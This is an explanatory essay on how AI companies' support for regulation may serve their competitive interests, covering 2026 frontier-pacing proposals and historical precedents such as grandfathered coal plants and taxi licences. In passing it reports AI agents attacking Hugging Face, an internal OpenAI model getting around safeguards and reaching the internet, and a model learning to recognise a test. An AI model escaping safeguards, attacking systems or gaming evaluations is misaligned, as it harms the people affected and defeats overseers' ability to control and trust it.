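A company can also support a rule because the rule will hurt its competitors. In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman named this strategy "raising rivals' costs". Suppose mandatory testing costs every developer $50 million a year. A large developer can afford that, but a small one closes, and $80 million of its yearly profit passes to the large one. The large developer then gains a net $30 million a year, even if the tests find nothing.

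In the two-company example, by contrast, both companies would oppose the rule if the tests were useless. Each would pay $50 million for testing and still lose $200 million to accidents, leaving it with $250 million instead of $300 million. Lawmakers can therefore tell the motives apart by asking whether a company would still gain from a rule if the tests did no good. If it would, its support is not evidence that the rule makes anyone safer.

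Rules about timing need the same scrutiny. If every developer must wait 60 days before using a new model, a company three months ahead stays three months ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) made a related objection to Anthropic's call for a slower pace, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

A rule that stopped each developer at a fixed level of capability until it proved its safeguards could be harder on the leader than a rule that made every developer wait equally long. The leader would reach the limit first, and rivals could catch up while it worked on the proof. If the leader then had to share its safety methods, rivals might pass the limit soon after it did. The leader's support for such a rule would therefore be more convincing than its support for an equal wait.

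### What developers asked for in 2026

In July 2026, AI company employees described the problem in much the same terms as the payoff table. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warns that companies and countries face "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. Stan (2026) reported the letter on 28 July in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and it later reached 1,171 signatures. The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, though they signed as individuals.

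The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for a slowdown, but they did not ask for an immediate one. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing those tools before the government gets involved.

Amodei (2026) turned the idea into a plan on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for urgency. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved in ways that could be catastrophic in a more capable system. Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over computers across the internet within 6 to 12 months.

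The plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. AI companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, while the United States kept its controls on chip exports to China. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei noted that some kinds of coordination in the second step are legally difficult and need government support. Rivals that agree to limit what they produce can break antitrust law, so even companies that all want to slow down may need a government to arrange it.

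The other companies answered quickly. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Altman later said that the pace should be slower than it could be, and that safety measures have significant costs that are well worth paying, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (ABC News, 2026).

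Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and SpaceX's Elon Musk backed the direction of Amodei's plan (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, another strong developer, opposed a coordinated slowdown, ABC News reported.

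On 30 November Amodei proposed a law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises its five principles:

- **Risk assessment.** Developers would assess a frontier model whenever they begin to train it or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** A government agency or licensed outside body would test models, with power to block a release or internal training.
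- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do in some banks.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- **Pacing the frontier.** Above set levels of capability, developers could not train or deploy a model unless its safety and security had improved to match.

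Amodei did not ask for the usual concessions in return. Mowshowitz quotes him opposing broad preemption of state laws and saying that obeying the new law should not shield a company from lawsuits. VandeHei and Allen quote the reason for wanting legislation: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." This position comes closer than any other developer's public position to the view that equal treatment is enough.

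OpenAI made its own proposal the same day in *People must remain in control of the future*, where Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious labs don't fall behind.

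OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely words. A model that predicts better has a lower score. A regulator could use perplexity to compare companies on one scale if they all used the same text and counted words the same way. But two models with equal scores can differ greatly in what later training has taught them to do.

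Constantin notes that the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In the payoff table, both companies still rush under a rule with no inspector and no penalty. Hassabis was even less specific. VandeHei and Allen report that he endorsed British Prime Minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI and looked forward to working with governments.

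### What companies do alone

Both leading companies have accepted some delay without waiting for a law. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI postponed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around safeguards and reached the internet. OpenAI later said the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

Anthropic delayed its next generation of models without an incident to prompt it. It moved the start of pretraining from November to January, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up nearly half its lead.

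Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, adds that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable, though it can still use it for safety and security work.

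Those 14 days are a quarter or less of the wait that Amodei wants in law. Anthropic will wait two weeks alone, but its chief executive would accept two or three months if rivals had to do the same, which gives a rough idea of how much equal treatment matters. However, Amodei describes the 14 days as an experiment that may grow longer, so the company might accept a longer wait on its own.

Other steps are openly conditional on what rivals do. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic raised the idea of a global mechanism to slow or pause AI, but according to Scientific American, it said a pause could hold only if the leading labs took part and could credibly show that they had slowed. In 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. AiNews reports that the company promised to confirm the change in risk, announce any adjustment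 and stay more protective than the industry.

Amodei argues that companies can also influence one another without a law. In the November essay, Amodei says that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Those companies then often take an interest in the same practices. If careful testing helps attract staff or customers, it changes the payoffs, and rushing may no longer be the best choice.

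OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators fits this account, but evaluators burden a company far less than months of delay would. Mowshowitz also doubts the bargain, because a company that stays near the front to set an example also speeds up the race. Some observers don't believe the companies want to slow down at all. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that Anthropic's earlier proposal was not a genuine call to slow down.

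Investors did not seem alarmed by the delays. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading after the November essay, Parekh notes. One morning's trading can't show why they rose. Investors may have thought the delays would cost the company little, or hoped for a law that would hold back Anthropic's rivals.

Supporting a law that nobody has written is also easier than supporting a particular bill. By early December, the calls had produced no new federal rule for the companies to accept or resist, apart from a voluntary accord they signed at the White House.

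### Developers outside the rule

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". In a post that VandeHei and Allen quote, Sacks argued that large developers can absorb the fixed cost of compliance across a single family of models, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models businesses are building. Limiting the law to companies at or near the frontier would answer much of that objection. But it would leave a gap around smaller models that people can download and strip of their safeguards, which safety advocates have long worried about.

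Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have a stronger complaint about the duties themselves. They can test a model before publishing it, but they can't stop a stranger from using it for AI research during a 90-day wait or recall it if a regulator changes its mind. A law that required developers to keep controlling every copy would effectively ban open weights. A law that exempted open-weight models would let their developers compete at the frontier without the same duties.

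A rule that slows American developers could also let foreign ones catch up. Amodei estimates that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. Suppose an American company trains two generations of models a year and waits 90 days after each. If the wait stopped all progress, the company would lose 180 days a year, and a Chinese rival six months behind would catch up in about a year. But the company's staff and older models could keep working during the wait. If they kept up two-thirds of the usual pace, the company would lose 60 days a year and its lead would last about three years.

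Amodei's reply relies mainly on chips. Developers need huge numbers of advanced chips to train a frontier model, and American companies design most of these chips. If export controls slow Chinese developers, American developers can be more cautious. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three bills on the subject, including the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check where exported chips are. These controls have opponents. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has been at odds with Amodei over China and open models, according to Parekh. The controls also do little about a downloaded model, which can run on far fewer chips than it took to train.

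Conditions on market access could bind foreign companies that want American or European customers. A government could let a company sell a frontier model, or a cloud service host it, only if the model had passed the same tests as domestic ones. The Montreal Protocol similarly banned its members from buying CFCs from countries that had not joined. Market access conditions would work best for hosted models and large business customers. They would not prevent private copying or constrain a developer whose own country offered enough customers and money.

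An **international agreement** could cover those developers too, if their governments joined. Anthropic has cited treaties on medium-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. The United States and the Soviet Union signed such a treaty in 1987, destroyed 2,692 missiles and inspected each other's bases. The United States left in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile, and American officials also complained that the treaty did not bind China. The bargain in the payoff table would also fail if breaches had no adequate penalty or a strong rival stayed outside the rule.

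China would need a reason to join an AI agreement. Amodei proposes that it cooperate on safety while the United States keeps limiting its supply of chips, which Chinese officials could see as an attempt to lock in an American lead. Under the Montreal Protocol, late industrialisers got extra time and money, and risked losing trade if they stayed out. The nearest AI equivalent so far is a modest step, a hotline for reporting incidents that the White House has set up with China and Amodei has welcomed.

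Lawmakers who can't wait for a treaty could borrow the Protocol's starting condition. A law could require testing, security and incident reporting immediately, since those duties take little time. The longest waits would begin only when countries with, say, two-thirds of the world's frontier computing power had adopted similar rules. Companies would then have less reason to fear slowing down alone. But any country with more than a third of that computing power could keep the waits from starting, so lawmakers would still need domestic authority to stop a plainly dangerous model.

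## The case against paying for industry's consent

Every design described so far gives developers something in return for accepting it, even if only the assurance that rivals must obey too. Some critics think lawmakers should refuse to bargain. Those who oppose corporate power want tougher rules than companies would agree to, while those who oppose regulation suspect that any rule a large company supports will protect that company from competition. Three ideas that American economists developed in the 1970s and 1980s support both objections.

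### Why companies might want regulation

The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually obtains the regulation it wants, and that this regulation is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Governments can forbid and compel in ways that companies can't, and an industry can use that power to get subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products or fix prices.

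Stigler thought industries often prefer protection to cash because newcomers would claim a share of the cash. By Stigler's figures, limits on imported oil cost American consumers at least $5 billion a year, though $2.5 billion in cash would have benefited refiners as much. The $5 billion came to about $25 a person, too little to make most voters study oil policy. The refiners had far more at stake and could offer politicians money and votes.

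Stigler tested the theory on trucks, which took business from the railways. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. States set looser weight limits where farmers owned more trucks, where railways mostly carried freight over distances too long for trucks, and where roads were better. These factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheeled trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheeled ones. Stigler also studied when states began to license occupations such as barbering and dentistry, and admitted that those results were not robust.

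An essay in ProMarket objects that Stigler "overclaims". Stigler treated rules that hurt an industry as rare exceptions, yet the acid rain law made power companies cut their emissions by about half. Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, defends a milder version of Stigler's view, in which a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favour large firms (Conversable Economist, *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022). This version is more useful to lawmakers because it directs them to check how a worthwhile rule might favour those firms.

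Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s and expected companies to oppose the costly ones. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he recalls that some companies were instead afraid that the economists would get rid of these rules. The title refers to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because the laws shut down their legal competitors for a day.

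A law that bootleggers support can still be a good one, since the Baptists may be right about alcohol. But the bootleggers' support affects which law passes, because a coalition that needs them will close the bars but won't crack down on bootlegging. AI safety campaigners who ally with a leading developer could similarly get a law that requires the tests the developer already runs but leaves out the penalties it fears.

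Yandle also expected such bargains to be hard to undo, because the winners had paid for them and would defend them. The bargains tend to break when outside conditions change. AT&T's telephone monopoly, for example, weakened after microwave and satellite links created new ways to compete.

### The transitional gains trap

A privilege can be hard to remove even when it no longer makes its owners unusually rich. Tullock (1975), in *The Transitional Gains Trap*, explained that the privilege's value becomes part of the price of whatever people must own to benefit from it. Taxi licences are the standard example.

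Suppose a city gives free licences to 1,000 taxi drivers and never issues another. As the city grows, the shortage of taxis lets each driver earn $10,000 a year more than they could without the restriction. If investors want a 5% annual return, a licence will sell for $200,000, because 5% of $200,000 is $10,000. A driver who got the licence free and sells it gains $200,000. The buyer earns the same extra $10,000 a year but has to spend it on interest, and ends up no better off than a driver in a city with no restriction.

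Passengers still pay an extra $10 million a year in fares. But if the city now lets anyone drive a taxi, each current owner loses $200,000, and the people who received the windfall have already taken it and left. Compensating the owners would cost taxpayers $200 million. Kay (2004), in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, concludes that the damage from restrictive licensing is usually irreversible, and that governments should think carefully before introducing it.

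New York's taxi licences, called medallions, cost $10 in 1937, and the city kept their number at around 12,000 for decades, according to Living Economics. At the peak they sold for over $1 million. The Robert Schalkenbach Foundation notes that many buyers were drivers who had taken out loans, and that the city raised $855 million from medallion sales between 2004 and 2014. Prices collapsed in late 2014, as Uber and similar services carried passengers without medallions. When 16 medallions came up for auction in 2019, 13 drew no bids and the other three sold for under $140,000 each. The loss fell on people who had bought their medallions at full price.

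A company's share price could include the value of an AI concession in the same way. If a permanent liability shield saved a developer $200 million a year, it would add about $4 billion to the company's value at the same 5% return. The founders and early investors would collect that gain. A pension fund that bought shares later would pay for the shield in the share price and lose that money if Congress repealed it. Lawmakers considering repeal would therefore face the company's opposition and the prospect of hurting investors who had never profited from the shield.

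A shield that lasted only three years would be worth about $545 million, so companies would have much less to defend, as long as investors believe that it will end. Lawmakers can also make a concession easy to cancel. In the 1990 acid rain law, Congress stated that an emission permit was not a property right and that the government could limit or end it. But a company will give up less in return for a concession it may lose.

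### The charge against AI companies

The media scholar Dave Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere about the dangers of AI, but argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that sincerity isn't enough, because Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned". Karpf points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public.

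Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government requires them and can punish the bank. Without that threat, the evaluators would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Karpf would instead make AI companies liable when their products hack websites, and enforce the law strictly enough that the companies slowed down to avoid fines.

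Karpf predicted that the industry would not ask for harsh penalties for itself. Amodei's November proposals were harsher than Karpf expected, since they would let the government block a model and would give developers no shield from lawsuits, but Amodei risked little by making them while no such bill existed. Conscience and profit can also align, because competing developers that lose enough from accidents can earn more under a strict rule.

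Other critics of corporate power share Karpf's conclusion. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) calls President Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. An exemption that let rivals agree on how fast to develop models could also help them avoid competing in other ways. An essay in The New Republic adds that executives gain authority by describing their products as almost mystical, because nobody else then seems qualified to regulate them.

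David Sacks, the Trump adviser who called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" in November, wants the opposite remedy. In an earlier exchange, he said that government testing would create long queues for approval and handicap the United States against China, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). He also called frontier AI "too powerful to centralize". In The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), the conservative commentator Erick Erickson draws a comparison with the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and approved no new major carriers in 40 years.

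Sacks and Karpf both expect companies to shape any rule they support, but Sacks concludes that Washington should regulate less, while Karpf concludes that it should regulate against the companies' wishes. Stigler's theory doesn't show which of them is right, because an industry can profit from having no rule as well as from having one. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that administration officials pressed Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop AI safety and transparency bills, and this pressure benefited the developers that would have had to comply. Anyone who asks which companies benefit from Amodei's plan should also ask which companies benefit from having no plan.

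### When voters already want a rule

The practical argument against bargaining is that lawmakers needn't offer companies concessions when public pressure is high. Under the acceptance condition, a company needs a smaller concession as tougher laws become more likely. Critics can point to the November 2026 midterm elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that they flipped at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts.

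The industry's election spending achieved little. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, calculates from campaign filings that super PACs focused on AI had spent $72.3 million by 6 November. (Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.) Groups that favour lighter rules spent $27.9 million of this, and groups that favour AI safety or want to curb the industry's power spent $44.4 million. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that the pro-industry groups struggled to turn spending into victories. Two of the groups opposing them tried to defeat 11 candidates, and all 11 lost. The industry also lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres.

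These results are weaker evidence than they look. The industry's opponents spent about 60% more than its allies, so the election doesn't show public anger overcoming a richer lobby. It is also hard to tell how many of the 11 would have lost anyway in such a one-sided election. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The poll also combined AI with data centres, and a voter who opposes a data centre because of electricity bills may have no opinion on how long a developer should wait before using a new model.

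Hashim nevertheless thinks that strong AI legislation is now much more likely. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that voters backed limits on AI and that her party can't wait until the 2028 presidential election to deliver them.

They may have to, because President Trump can veto any federal bill, as Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each house. The morning after the election, Hashim thought the Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. With those numbers, they would still need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives if every member voted. Trump's position isn't entirely fixed, though. Platformer reports that the administration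 was quietly reviving the idea of government review before release, which its own officials had once mocked.

The veto makes a tough federal law less likely, but it doesn't apply to state laws, which were the threat in the earlier example. If the election raised the chance of those laws from 50% to 75%, the price of the developer's acceptance fell from $100 million a year to nothing. Lawmakers who granted a permanent concession in October would then have committed the public to paying for consent they could have had for free a month later. Nobody knows how much the election changed the odds, and a company may expect public attention to fade before the states act.

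A company's endorsement may also do little to help a bill pass. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that by October lawmakers and White House officials were coming to see AI executives as a political liability. Amodei's November essay met a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). If a chief executive's support loses a bill as many votes as it wins, lawmakers have no reason to make concessions to get it.

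### What refusing to bargain could cost

Lawmakers still need what companies know. Democrats will gain the power to run congressional investigations in January, and a committee can force a developer to hand over documents, but only if it knows what to ask for. A developer's engineers may know that a model has learned to recognise a particular test, but a company fighting its regulator has little reason to volunteer that. Reporting duties and whistleblower protections would reduce this problem, but the regulator would still need its own engineers to understand the answers.

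A hostile industry can also delay a law for years, as the disputes over acid rain and CFCs showed.

Suppose a strict AI law would prevent 100 units of harm a year, but companies could delay it for three years. A version with a permanent concession would prevent 80 units a year and start immediately. After nine years, the strict law would have prevented 600 units and the weaker one 720. The totals would be equal after 15 years, and the strict law would lead from then on. The critics' case is therefore stronger for a risk that will last for decades than for one that may peak within a few years. Amodei's warning about a swarm of AI agents concerned the next 6 to 12 months. If that is roughly right, it could be worth accepting a lasting flaw elsewhere in the law to bring the most urgent duties into force sooner.

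Holding out for a better law can also end in no law. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI makes this point about SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and New York's RAISE Act. It accepts that critics found real faults in both bills, but argues that the bills were far better than the average AI bill and that, if such bills failed, worse laws or none would probably follow. The commentary answers people who thought the bills too burdensome, but the same reasoning applies to people who reject a bill because it concedes too much. This reasoning doesn't justify every concession, since a law that changes nothing can be worse than none if it persuades voters that Congress has dealt with the problem.

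Winning over some companies can weaken the others' opposition. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI was the most supportive of the bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Once one leading developer says that it can meet a standard, its rivals can't easily claim that the standard is impossible. In Stigler's account of politics, a small group with a common interest is effective because it can organise easily, an advantage it loses if its members want different things. Lawmakers can bring about such a split without making concessions at the public's expense. In Illinois, they won two leading developers' support for audits without granting a liability shield.

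The talks also show the limits of this tactic. Support from part of the industry can remove an obstacle to legislation without winning enough votes to pass it. Congress still had no consensus in September, and no law followed.

### Whose interest a company's support serves

Motives are hard to observe and usually mixed. Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists support the same law, so their support alone doesn't reveal what either group wants. Lawmakers can learn more by changing the bill and seeing who still supports it. A company that wants a rule because it reduces danger should still support it after lawmakers remove the parts that benefit only the company.

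| Change to the bill | What the company would lose |
|---|---|
| Exempt developers whose models are well behind the frontier | The burden the rule puts on smaller rivals |
| End any exemption or legal shield after three years | Most of the concession's value to shareholders |
| Let evaluators publish without the company's approval | Control over embarrassing findings |
| Raise fines until they would deter the largest developers | The option of treating fines as a business expense |

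A company can object to one of these changes in good faith. It might reasonably fear that evaluators would publish instructions for an attack, or that an exempt developer would soon catch up with the frontier. But it should then accept a narrower fix, such as a short delay before publication to remove dangerous details. A company also risks little by endorsing a change that it expects to fail, so its position is better evidence of its intentions when a vote is close.

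Amodei's proposals do well on part of this test because they spare developers well behind the frontier and don't ask for a legal shield. They may do less well on publication, because Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly sought control over it in private talks.

Campaign donations are another way to check developers' public statements. Greg Brockman co-wrote OpenAI's November call for limits on superintelligence. Gage reports that he and Anna Brockman also gave $25 million to Leading the Future, the main pro-industry network in the midterms, which wants a single federal law to replace state AI laws. The two positions are compatible if the federal law contains strict limits. Otherwise, the network's success would remove the state laws that give developers a reason to accept any limits.

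## Do exemptions and delays end?

Supporters of transition relief describe it as a temporary exemption or delay for companies, with the full duty applying once old products wear out or a deadline passes. Tullock's example of taxi licences suggests that a concession can instead last for decades, because its holders come to depend on it. American air pollution law, American chemicals law and the international rules for banks are all old enough to show whether their concessions ended.

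### Power plants that outlived their exemption

The Clean Air Act of 1970 limited the sulphur dioxide that new power plants could emit and exempted existing plants. In 1977 Congress also required new coal boilers to remove up to 90% of the sulphur dioxide that their fuel would otherwise release, which in practice meant installing a scrubber. A scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost between $25 million and $150 million, according to *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022).

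According to Hsu (2006), Congress spared the old plants partly to respect their owners' reliance on the earlier rules and partly because adding controls later costs more. Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, adds a political reason. Workers and owners at an existing plant know what they would lose, but a plant that hasn't been built has no workers to object. Strict standards for new plants also hold back rivals, which is what Stigler thought industries wanted from regulation.

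Lawmakers expected the exemption to end gradually as the plants aged and closed. They thought a coal plant lasted about 30 years, and Senator Howard Baker predicted that most of the 200 plants then over 20 years old would close within 5 to 20 years. But Bialek and colleagues calculate that more than 40% of the coal boilers running in 1977 were still running in 2018. In 2010, units from 1978 or earlier produced 45% of the electricity from fossil fuels and 75% of the sulphur dioxide, according to GAO's *Air Emissions and Electricity Generation at U.S. Power Plants*.

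The exemption gave owners a reason to keep old plants open. Suppose an old plant costs $40 million a year to run, rising by $2 million each year. A new plant would cost $50 million a year, including construction, so the owner replaces the old one after five years. If a law adds $20 million a year to the cost of new plants only, the owner waits 15 years. If the law added $20 million a year to both, the owner would still replace the old plant after five years.

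Such a law can increase pollution for a long time. If the old plant emits 40,000 tons a year and a new one without a scrubber emits 20,000, emissions over the 15 years total 400,000 tons with no law and 600,000 tons with the exemption. If the eventual replacement has a scrubber and emits only 4,000 tons a year, it takes another 12.5 years to offset the extra 200,000 tons.

### The fight over routine maintenance

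Congress did provide for a plant to lose its exemption if the owner made a "modification", meaning a physical change that increased emissions. The EPA didn't count routine maintenance, repair and replacement as modifications, so an owner could rebuild parts of a plant and keep the exemption by describing the work as routine maintenance. According to court documents that Bialek and colleagues cite, some of Duke Energy's exempt plants were often or always out of service by the late 1980s. Between 1988 and 2000, Duke replaced or redesigned parts of the boilers, at several times the original cost of the whole generating unit.

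The EPA was slow to challenge this kind of work. In 1988 it decided that a Wisconsin utility's plan to overhaul several old units was not routine, and a federal appeals court agreed in 1990. The agency then spent most of the decade trying to define routine maintenance more precisely. On 3 November 1999 the Justice Department sued seven utilities, and the EPA issued an order against the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company (Congressional Research Service, *Air Quality and Electricity*). Some of the disputed work was 15 to 20 years old. The government wanted the owners to install modern controls or close the plants, and to pay up to $27,500 for each day of violation.

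The utilities replied that the EPA changed the rule after they had done the work. They also argued that strict enforcement would stop them from making their plants more efficient. Their best example was Detroit Edison, which proposed in 2000 to replace failing turbine blades with a better design that used less fuel. An EPA official ruled that this was a major modification. The company kept its exemption only by agreeing not to run the plant harder than before, according to *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2006).

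In 2003, under President George W. Bush, the EPA came close to abolishing the trigger. Its new rule would have let owners replace equipment worth up to 20% of a unit's replacement value and call it routine, even if emissions rose. At that rate, an owner could in principle have renewed an entire unit in five yearly steps. A federal appeals court suspended the rule before it took effect and struck it down in March 2006. Congress had written "any physical change", and the judges held that an agency could ignore the word "any" only in a "Humpty Dumpty world". The EPA appealed to the Supreme Court and included the opinion in its *Appendix to the Petition for Writ of Certiorari*.

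Neither a loose definition nor a strict one solved the underlying problem. Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, accept that the looser rule would have encouraged some useful upgrades but argue that it would have discouraged others that owners would otherwise have made. They conclude that exemptions without significant limits create bad incentives and that fairness doesn't justify them.

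Enforcement produced results at some companies. The Wisconsin utility eventually settled, agreeing to cut about 105,000 tons of pollution a year at five plants and pay a $3.2 million penalty, according to the EPA's *Wisconsin Electric Power Company (WEPCO) Clean Air Act Civil Settlement*. But in 2004, 27 years after Congress tightened the law, 56% of large coal boilers still had no controls for either sulphur dioxide or nitrogen oxides, according to the National Research Council's *New Source Review for Stationary Sources of Air Pollution* (2006). GAO's *Air Pollution* found that the EPA did not keep complete records of which plants had permits.

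A fixed end date would have made most of this litigation unnecessary. In 1998 Senator Patrick Leahy introduced a bill that would have required every old unit to meet the standards for new ones within ten years. That bill and a similar one from Senator Joseph Lieberman failed, according to *Billboards and Big Utilities*. By then the owners had two decades of investment in old plants to defend.

### How much the exemption mattered

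An old plant may stay open for reasons unrelated to its exemption. In February 2026 the Tennessee Valley Authority's board voted to keep running two coal plants, from 1955 and 1973, that it had planned to close in 2027 and 2028. ENR's *EPA Rolls Back Pollutant Rules for Mercury and Air Toxins* reports that President Trump had replaced three of the board's members the year before. Researchers therefore have to estimate how long owners would have kept such plants open without the exemption.

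Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993) studied 44 private utilities between 1969 and 1983, using differences in how strictly states regulated. They estimated that regulation made the average plant 3.29 years older, an increase of about 25%, but the extra age had no statistically significant effect on sulphur dioxide emissions. Stavins suggests that older plants may not have been much dirtier in those years, because new plants had stopped becoming more fuel-efficient. The study period also ended six years after the 1977 law, when few of the new plants with scrubbers can have been running. Emissions per unit of electricity would have been about 35% higher with no regulation, so a law with a large exemption was still much better than no law.

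Bushnell and Wolfram studied plant retirements from 1981 to 2002. New plants faced tougher requirements in counties that failed federal air standards, so the exemption should have been most valuable there. Yet old units in counties that failed the ozone standard were about three times as likely to retire as similar units elsewhere. Where most of the state also failed, however, companies had few places to build a replacement under easier rules, and old units tended to stay open longer. Bushnell and Wolfram call this evidence "intriguing, but not conclusive".

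They then used data on nearly 900 coal units to test the utilities' complaint about enforcement. Plants that already had scrubbers had little to fear from losing their exemption, so they served as a comparison group. From 1998 to 2002, when the threat of lawsuits was greatest, plants without scrubbers spent about 6% less on capital, though most versions of the estimate were not statistically significant. Their fuel efficiency did not measurably fall. The published version, *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2012), also found lower investment but no discernible effect on emissions. The utilities were probably right that the modification rule discouraged investment, but wrong that it made plants much less efficient.

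*Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) provides the newest estimates. It compares exempt boilers with boilers that had to meet the 1977 standards, and uses new data on state rules to separate the effect of the exemption from that of other regulations. The exemption lowered a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, and kept it running about 1,150 hours more each year. Those retirement figures imply a yearly rate of about 4% without the exemption and 1.6% with it. At those rates, 44% of boilers would survive 20 years without the exemption, and 72% would with it.

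The team estimates the harm from the extra sulphur dioxide at up to $2.5 billion a year. Its 2022 draft estimated $65 billion for 1998 alone, so the dollar estimates are much less certain than the finding that exempt boilers lasted longer. Results from other industries are mixed. According to Stavins, Becker and Henderson found that the exemption kept old chemical plants in business. Bialek and colleagues, however, cite a study that found no significant effect on the age of printing and paint factories.

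An exemption for existing products ends sooner when the products wear out sooner, as cars do. American emissions standards for 1981 raised the price of new cars but exempted old ones, so people kept their old cars longer. Stavins reports the economist Howard Gruenspecht's estimate that new car sales fell by 2% to 5% over five years and that carbon monoxide emissions were about 1% higher over the first four. By 1990, however, most of the old cars had been scrapped, and carbon monoxide emissions were 4.5% below the level expected without the standards, while hydrocarbon emissions were 15% below it.

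### A chemicals law without deadlines

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 favored existing products even more. The EPA's first inventory listed about 62,000 chemicals already in commerce, and all of them could stay on the market without a safety review. Companies did not have to produce data on an old chemical unless the EPA ordered tests.

To order tests, the EPA usually had to show that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that many people were exposed to it. This was hard without the data the tests would have produced. Each order also required a formal rule, which could take years. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office reported that the agency had required testing of fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals. It had restricted only five chemicals or groups of chemicals, and Congress had ordered the restrictions on one of them, the industrial compounds known as PCBs.

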